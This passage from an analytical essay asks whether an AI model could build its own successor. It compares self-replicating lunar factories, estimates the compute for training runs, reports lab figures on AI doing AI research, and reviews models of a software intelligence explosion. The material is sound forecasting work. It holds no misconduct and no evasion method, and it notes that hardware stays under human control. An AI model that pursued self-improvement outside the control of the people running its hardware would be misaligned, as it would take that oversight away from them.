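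Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest from Earth. They call the imports "vitamin parts", after the nutrients an animal needs but can't make. The study also mentions closure of 90–96%, but this figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that don't copy themselves. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the lunar design aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The design even includes a chip-making facility of about 7 tonnes.

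### The cost of the last 4%

Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure, so each copy of it needs 4 tonnes of imports. The factory and all its copies each make one copy per year. After ten years there are 1,024 factories, of which 1,023 are copies, so total imports are 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes. Importing 1,023 complete factories would mean shipping 102,300 tonnes, or 25 times as much.

Incomplete closure doesn't prevent the first steps, but imports double every year along with the number of factories. The last column shows what happens if Earth can deliver at most 40 tonnes a year and the factories don't stockpile imports.

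| Year | Factories, unlimited imports | Imports that year, in tonnes | Total imports, in tonnes | Factories, at most 40 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 60 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 124 | 26 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 508 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,092 | 76 |

The limit has no effect for four years, and then growth slows to ten factories a year. Stockpiling would not help much, because ten years of deliveries would supply only 400 tonnes, enough for 100 copies. Raising closure to 99% would reduce imports to 1 tonne per copy, but after two more doublings the factories would need as many tonnes of imports each year as before. Only full closure would remove the limit, and growth could then continue until the factories ran short of something else.

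Mass can also be a misleading measure of closure. In a space factory design described by the National Space Society, only about 3% of the input comes from Earth. That 3% includes dopants, the chemicals that give semiconductors their electrical properties. Dopants make up about 0.014% of the total input by mass, but without them the factory could not make working solar cells.

The best parts to import are light ones that take heavy equipment to make, such as computer chips. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the mass of a chip-making machine at roughly 35,000 times the mass of a chip. At one chip a minute, the machine takes about 24 days to make its own mass in chips. Freitas and Merkle expect molecular machines to do this much faster, citing a proposed arm that could place its own mass in atoms in about four seconds. But the arm exists only as a design, so it provides no evidence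 about how well real factories can do.

### Starting without a complete factory

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing much less than 100 tonnes. The first generation has a mass of about 7.7 tonnes and includes diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. This equipment can't build a copy of itself, but it can build a second generation out of poor alloys, so the new machines are about 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. Later generations improve the materials and add new kinds of machine.

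Earth supplies complete electronics boxes at first and later only the chips. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics by mass, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of it. Later generations need dust-free buildings to make chips, so the third generation also builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment to put them up.

Metzger and colleagues test the plan in a spreadsheet model with two years per generation. At the fastest building rate, the lunar industry needs a total of 41 tonnes from Earth and grows to about 40,000 tonnes. At half that rate, it needs 12 tonnes from Earth but grows to only 156 tonnes. When the model leaves out chip-making on the Moon, imports grow exponentially, as in the 96% example.

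In the model, extra time can also replace equipment. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine and the schedule stays the same, Earth has to land 83 tonnes instead of 41, because the early generations need more robots. If the schedule can stretch by six to eight years, the landed mass doesn't have to rise. Slow printing could also stretch the schedule. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues assumed 0.5 kilograms an hour and suggested casting many parts in moulds to go faster.

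Launch would cost about $0.5 billion for 12 tonnes landed on the Moon, compared with $4 billion for 100 tonnes, assuming $10,000 per kilogram to reach Earth orbit and 4 kilograms in orbit for every kilogram landed. These figures leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying the people who control them. Nobody has built either lunar system. The model shows that the plan is consistent with its assumptions, which include robots that learn to do factory work with little supervision.

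A contributor to *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) doubted that industry in space could grow as fast as the lunar plans assume, with output doubling in about a year. The fastest growth he knew of in a real economy was Japan's, at about 10% a year, which doubles output in a little over seven years. Robots might remove the limit that human labour places on growth, but there is no historical example of this.

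### Who designs the later stages?

The same contributor reported a second doubt among some economists, who thought that Japan had grown so fast only because it could invest in technology that others had already invented. Metzger and colleagues rely on a similar advantage. They expect lunar industry to advance through the equivalent of three centuries of technology in a few decades, partly because engineers on Earth can provide the knowledge. The lunar machines have to make and adapt equipment that people already understand.

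Freitas and Gilbreath also leave improvement to people, saying that later factories could be made better than the first through "remote design and control". Supervision can take much less labour than the work itself, even if the robots don't design better robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese company's plan for a plant in which robots would make robots. The company expected yearly output to grow from $70 million to $300 million in five years, while the staff grew only from 100 to 200.

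*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites computer viruses as proof that artificial systems can achieve full information closure. A virus needs a computer to run on, but it contains all the information needed to direct its own copying. However, like von Neumann's copier, it only has to preserve existing instructions, whereas a better successor needs new ones.

A design, unlike parts, has to be imported only once. In the example with 1,023 copies, every copy needs its own 4 tonnes of imported parts, but the factories are identical, so one design is enough for all of them and adding more takes no further design work. If the design takes up 272 billion bits, a radio link that carries 10 million bits per second can send it in less than eight hours, and the factories can then copy it for each other.

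A line of improving factories needs a new design for every generation. If each design takes engineers three years, and they can't start one until they have tested the previous one, six generations take at least 18 years, however fast the factories build. Guix avoids this delay because programmers had written the source code for every stage before the build began. The Guix build shows that a tiny program can start a process that ends with GCC, but not that the program could have worked out how to write GCC.

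## Is the builder of an AI model the model, the laboratory or the economy?

A language model can write training code and plan experiments, but its successor gets most of its abilities from a training run on many thousands of processors, which the laboratory developing the model often doesn't own. Whether the builder has enough resources therefore depends on whether we count the builder as one running copy of the model, the laboratory, or the economy that supplies the laboratory.

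### One copy and one training run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for that token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters to improve it.

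Consider an imaginary model under these assumptions:

- It has a trillion parameters, all active, and one copy produces 50 tokens a second.
- Its successor is the same size, and training the successor takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations.
- Processors are as efficient at producing text as at training, and any number of them can share the work without loss.

One copy performs 2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ operations a second. If its share of the hardware were used only to train the successor, training would take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 years.

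To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the laboratory would need hardware that performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That hardware could run about 580,000 copies of the existing model.

These results describe the same amount of computation, because 580,000 copies working for 100 days do as much as one copy does in 160,000 years. No processor lasts that long, so one copy can't train its successor on its own share of the hardware, which supports the overhead argument. Counting all the copies together as the maker answers that argument, because anyone who can train the successor in 100 days can also run 580,000 copies of the existing model, and together those copies have exactly as much hardware as the training takes. However, the same processors can't run all the copies and train the successor at once. If half run copies and half train the successor, 290,000 copies keep working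 and the training takes 200 days.

The assumption about efficiency makes both figures too high, though correcting them doesn't affect the argument. Processors usually do less arithmetic per second when producing text than when training, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If they work at a quarter of their training speed, the hardware runs about 145,000 copies, and one copy's share of it would need about 40,000 years.

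Memory is a separate requirement, set by the most data that must be held at once. The usual AI chip, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes. At 2 bytes each, the model's trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, so running it requires at least 25 chips. Those chips can run many copies at once, because all the copies use the same stored parameters. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because they also store the adjustment to each parameter and running averages of earlier adjustments. Training therefore requires 16 terabytes, or 200 chips, unless the maker moves some of the data to slower storage.

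We need figures for real hardware to see how the training time changes with the boundary. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used roughly half of its capacity for research and training in 2025. Epoch AI has also estimated the world's total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. The table assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

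| Hardware inside the boundary | H100 equivalents | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's share | 0.25 | 160,000 years |
| The fewest chips with enough memory for training | 200 | 200 years |
| A cluster for a 100-day run | 145,000 | 100 days |
| Half of OpenAI's capacity | 870,000 | 17 days |
| All of OpenAI's capacity | 1,740,000 | 8 days |
| The world's AI chips | 20,000,000 | 17 hours |

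Nobody could finish the run in 17 hours, because so many chips can't share one job without losing efficiency. The 100-day cluster is more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

### Who controls the hardware?

A developer with many users already needs a great deal of hardware for inference, the computation that runs a finished model. In the example, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the training run takes as much computation as 250 billion such answers. If a billion people each use 2,500 tokens a day, they reach that total in 100 days. A developer with enough hardware to serve them could therefore train the successor on that hardware in 100 days if it stopped serving them. OpenAI has around a billion users, and its roughly even split in 2025 is consistent with this estimate,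 although its users and models differ from those in the example.

The laboratory may not own any of these chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but the laboratories share those chips with cloud customers and other products. SpaceX, which also develops AI, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

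Premise 3 of the overhead argument, that a system can use only what it has, is plainly false of a laboratory that rents its processors. The model's 580,000 copies, however, have no right to the hardware they run on, and they can't start a training run unless the laboratory assigns processors to it or gives them the means to do so. The laboratory in turn depends on its contracts and on having the money to pay for them. So the calculation shows that the hardware for a successor exists wherever a developer can run a model on this scale, but not that the model could build one against the wishes of the people who control the hardware.

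### The final run is a small part of the cost

Developers do many training runs before the one that produces the released model. They try out methods on smaller models, generate training data and abandon ideas that don't work. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for all of this and for the final run, but not for serving users.

Epoch AI has broken down OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024:

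| Use | Cost in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Other research compute | about $4.5 billion |
| Inference | about $1.8 billion |

Press reports gave $3 billion for training and a further $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research in 2024. For the final run of GPT-4.5, it multiplied ranges for the number of chips, the hours and the rental price, which it put at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of all three ranges give about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The documents behind the press reports date from September 2024, so their figures for the end of the year are projections. They probably also leave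 out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

On these figures, final runs took about 10% of research compute. If the same share held in the example, the whole development of the successor would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the final run alone. One copy's hardware would need 1.6 million years to do this, but half of OpenAI's capacity would need about 166 days, so the work would still be within reach of a large laboratory.

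That tenfold figure is probably too high for any one successor, because a research budget also pays for other models and for knowledge that later models will use. Much of the budget goes into discovering what works, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned this could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A successor's maker benefits in the same way from its laboratory's earlier experiments.

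Whether each model takes more computation than the last also depends on whether we count only the final training run or all of the laboratory's development work. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

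An AI lab also pays for more than computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion, or 30%, on staff and everything else. A calculation that counts only chips therefore leaves out a large cost, although these figures come from projections near the end of that year. If AI takes over more of the staff's work, some of that cost will shift to inference.

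### Data, chips and power

A wider boundary includes the people who wrote the training data. At six operations per parameter per token, the example's 5 × 10²⁶ operations are enough to train on about 83 trillion tokens. A person who writes 1,000 words a day for 50 years produces about 24 million tokens, so writing the full amount would take about 3.4 million such people. Developers need less human writing than this because they reuse text and generate some of it with models, but the rest is still more than any laboratory's staff could write.

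Training a model on text doesn't use up the text, so the same collection can help train the next model. A chip, however, can do only one job at a time, needs power and eventually wears out. OpenAI reported a capacity of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the average use of 1.5 million American homes. The chips and power depend on factories, mines and power stations that no AI developer could run by itself.

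If the laboratory's resources count toward the new model, they must also count toward the model that builds it. The existing model also came from a laboratory with data, staff and rented chips, and most of these are still there when work on the next model begins. If the old model took 10²⁶ operations and the new one takes 5 × 10²⁶, the laboratory needs five times as much computation. It can run the same chips for longer or get more from the existing economy, though whether it can do so quickly enough is a separate question.

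### Chollet's case for civilisation

François Chollet would put the boundary around civilisation. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that intelligence doesn't belong to a brain alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage and answers it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet's argument goes roughly like this:

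1. What a mind can achieve depends on its body, education, tools and culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few problems to learn from.
2. People keep most of their ability to solve problems outside their brains, in books, computers and science.
3. Civilisation as a whole may eventually create AI that surpasses a single human mind, though no individual could.
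4. An AI will be in the same position as an individual. It will contribute to civilisation, and civilisation will build the better AI.
5. Improving one part of this system makes other parts into bottlenecks, so progress stays roughly linear even though the system improves itself.

Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He compares tuning only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't make the rest of the line faster.

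Steps 1 to 4 amount to an overhead argument in which the scarce resource is accumulated knowledge and tools. Step 5 is a different claim, about speed, and could be true even if an AI did build its own successor.

Yudkowsky thinks that step 4 relies on the unstated premise that no single system can get much further with a problem than a civilisation that has put a lot of effort into it. Chess and Go are counterexamples. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and far surpassed the best Go players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks what makes building AI different from these problems.

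He also objects to the step from "some experience is necessary" to "a lot of experience is necessary". An AI may need three days to learn what takes a person decades. Abilities also don't add up very well when many minds are combined. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together online, even though four strong players helped them.

### Testing both sides

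The examples from chess and Go refute the general premise, but they don't show that a model can do without the rest of civilisation. People designed AlphaGo Zero's learning method and supplied its processors. It didn't need what people had learned about Go because self-play generated all its training data. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, are similar because a program can measure the result immediately. But deciding which abilities a new model should have, or whether its medical advice is safe, depends on facts outside the computer.

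Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an intelligence explosion, without claiming to prove that one will happen. He suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might design molecular machines and stop relying on most of the human economy, but this is an assumption about the future, since nobody has built such machines.

Chollet's step from one person to one AI is also weak because a model, unlike a person, can be copied. A laboratory with enough hardware can run 580,000 copies, so the fact that no human brain has designed a greater one is weak evidence of what many copies could do. Each copy also starts with much of what people have written, because the model has trained on it. Chollet is right that the model depends on that knowledge, but the model inherits it and doesn't have to recreate it, much as von Neumann's machine copies its instruction tape without having to write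 one.

The dispute over linear progress is harder to settle, because the answer depends on what one measures. Chollet cites physics, mathematics and medicine, where he sees about as much progress in recent decades as in earlier ones. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent science but blames the way people organise it. He points to world economic output, which has grown exponentially. That refutes the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that knowledge alone compounds, because output also grows when there are more people and machines.

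The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have changed history, citing William James Sidis, a prodigy whose later life was rather sad. But he rejects the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks science has been accelerating because each advance provides tools for the next, such as computer simulations for physics, and that a simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Still, he expects the acceleration to come mainly from better tools, and he doesn't find it helpful to think of computer systems as a new species.

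Barak's simulated population is close to what the copies calculation describes, except that a model's copies, unlike people, all have the same training. They may therefore share the same blind spots, and 580,000 of them could have less varied ideas than a much smaller group of people.

Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if researchers could think 1,000 times as fast but had ordinary computers, and by a factor of at most 5 if processors became 1,000 times as fast but the researchers stayed the same. He had no data for either number, but AI laboratories have since provided some evidence about which part of the work delays the rest.

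The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once its model, Claude, was writing most of the code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic study in which AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. These reports are evidence against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck, but they support his more general point that speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

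### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic published its own estimate in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper rates research and development tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

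Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. The index measures a share of the work, not how important each task is to the next model. A company's messages may also describe some kinds of work in more detail than others.

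About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That is about 5% of the 580,000 copies in the example, although an agent may need more or less hardware than a copy.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system doesn't have to succeed every time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, at the time, people had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

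OpenAI gave newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026):

| Time a person would need | Agents succeeded alone, March 2026 | Agents succeeded alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

People still had to help with 54% of the shorter tasks and 65% of the longer ones. If a project consisted of five of the shorter tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish it without help about once in 50 attempts. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

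OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newer models, as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on its own safety scale, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. All the OpenAI and Anthropic figures so far come from the companies themselves. Success rates can rise because models improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them.

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see internal data and interview staff. The researchers measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before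 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that the pace has about doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the present 2, or 40%. The true share may be larger, because researchers were already using some AI during the earlier period.

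METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

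METR's estimate has limits too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

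Hours of work are easier to count than productivity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But agents can spend many hours working on ideas that came from people. OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the first stage of training had developed some solutions with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

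## Can AI research improve the next model without more hardware?

The imaginary successor in the copies calculation took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or 100 days on a cluster of 145,000 chips. Suppose researchers, whether people or AI agents, find a method that produces an equally good model with a third of the operations. The laboratory can then train the successor in 33 days. Or it can run the cluster for the full 100 days and get a better model, one that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with the old method. A more capable successor therefore doesn't necessarily need more hardware or time to build.

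Laboratories have been making gains of roughly this size every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. Other estimates in the paper range from a factor of 1.5 per year for the first stage of training small models to a factor of 10 for the whole training process.

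Better software can also reduce the computation needed to run a model. If each token takes half as many operations, the hardware that ran 580,000 copies can run 1.16 million, so the maker gets more research labour from the same chips.

But laboratories made these gains while also buying more chips, and the computation used in training grew four- to fivefold each year. The record therefore doesn't show how fast software would improve if the hardware stayed the same.

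### Returns on reinvested thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A mind can invest its thinking in better algorithms or faster hardware, which gives it more or better thinking to invest in the next round. The pace of improvement depends on the return on this reinvestment. Suppose a year's work on its own design makes a system 50% more productive. If the next 50% takes twice as much work, the improved system needs 2 ÷ 1.5 years, or 16 months. If it takes only 1.25 times as much work, the system needs 10 months.

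Yudkowsky drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to conclude that an intelligence explosion would happen and would last "months or years, or days or seconds" (quoted in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*). That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. More recent work has tried to measure the return in AI research itself.

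*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the idea with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same hardware then runs two AIs, which write two papers a month. The next doubling takes more papers because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. The table compares two rates at which the work gets harder.

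| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, if tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, if rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 10th | 512 | 39,366 | 77 | 77 | 0.15 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down, and the tenth doubling takes more than six years. If each needs one and a half times as many, progress speeds up so much that any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total. In a real system, some physical limit would stop the doublings.

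Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles each time the cumulative research put into it doubles. A "doubling" of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies on the same hardware. If r is constant, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. On fixed hardware, the previous doubling has also doubled the research labour. The time per doubling therefore changes each time by a factor of

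2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1 this factor is 1, so software improves at a steady exponential rate. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Such accelerating progress from better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs one and a half times as many.

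Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 32 times as good in 300 days. With r = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

An r below 1 doesn't support the one-step overhead argument, because each successor still fits on the existing hardware, even though it takes longer to develop than the last.

### Estimates of r

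Researchers can estimate r from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson report estimates from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in image recognition as its measure of effort there:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning problems | 1.1 |
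| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from rewards, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Estimates of r for image recognition range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that r was at least as high for language models. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to include gains that these measures miss, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would stop growing.

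Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
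| Returns get worse over the years to 2030 | 1.2 |

The range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6, and small changes in the adjustments can move the figure to the other side of 1. The second row multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7, from machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. A factor of 1.7 would have given a final estimate of about 1.02.

However large r is at first, it must eventually fall to zero, because no program could do expert research on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away this limit is by comparing AI with people. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10²⁸ to train, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before training is as efficient as human learning. That comparison leaves out the evolutionary search that produced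 the brain. They then add guesses about how much more efficient than human learning training could become, for a total gain of between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold.

With these ranges, their simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from hardware and software together. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt such an acceleration would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

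### The compute bottleneck

AI research takes computing power as well as thought, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the new researchers may spend their time waiting to run experiments. This is the compute-bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion.

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. Let L be research labour, K the compute available for experiments, and F the research effort they produce together. If the inputs have equal weights, a standard form is

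F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. For three values of σ the formula is simpler:

- σ = 0.5: F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)
- σ = 1: F = √(K × L)
- σ = 2: F = (½√K + ½√L)²

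The table starts from L = K = 1 and increases only the labour.

| Labour | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If compute and labour each have a weight of 50%, unlimited labour can at most double output at σ = 0.5. The ceiling can be much higher even when σ is below 1, and at σ = 0.8 it is 16 times the original output. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At σ = 0.5, lowering compute's weight from 50% to 10% raises it from 2 times the original output to 10 times.

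Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put F into an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Once AI can do everything that human researchers do, better algorithms increase L. If γ is the weight of compute, progress becomes explosive under these conditions:

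| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, F approaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. But in that case a fixed group of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is equivalent to r > 1 for any φ below 1. So an estimate of r above 1 from a period when researchers were also getting more compute isn't enough to predict acceleration.

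People can be a bottleneck in the same way until AI can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI research per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies of an AI can't make up for a task that none of them can perform, so gains in efficiency and capability aren't interchangeable. The paper's model doesn't include compute bottlenecks.

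### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how the amount of research compute per employee changed as wages and compute prices changed. They tried two versions of the production function:

| | Raw-compute version | Frontier-experiments version |
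|---|---|---|
| What labour combines with | Research compute | Research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models |
| Price of that input | Fell sharply compared with wages | Rose faster than wages |
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |

The raw-compute version suggests that labour can easily replace compute, while the frontier-experiments version suggests that it hardly can. The second version's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

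Both versions start with wages becoming a smaller share of research spending. When the price of one input falls, companies spend a larger share on it only if it can readily replace the other. Compute became cheaper and its share rose, which suggests that it can readily replace labour. But the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so experiments on models nearly that large became more expensive. If researchers need such experiments, companies spent a larger share on them as their price rose, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

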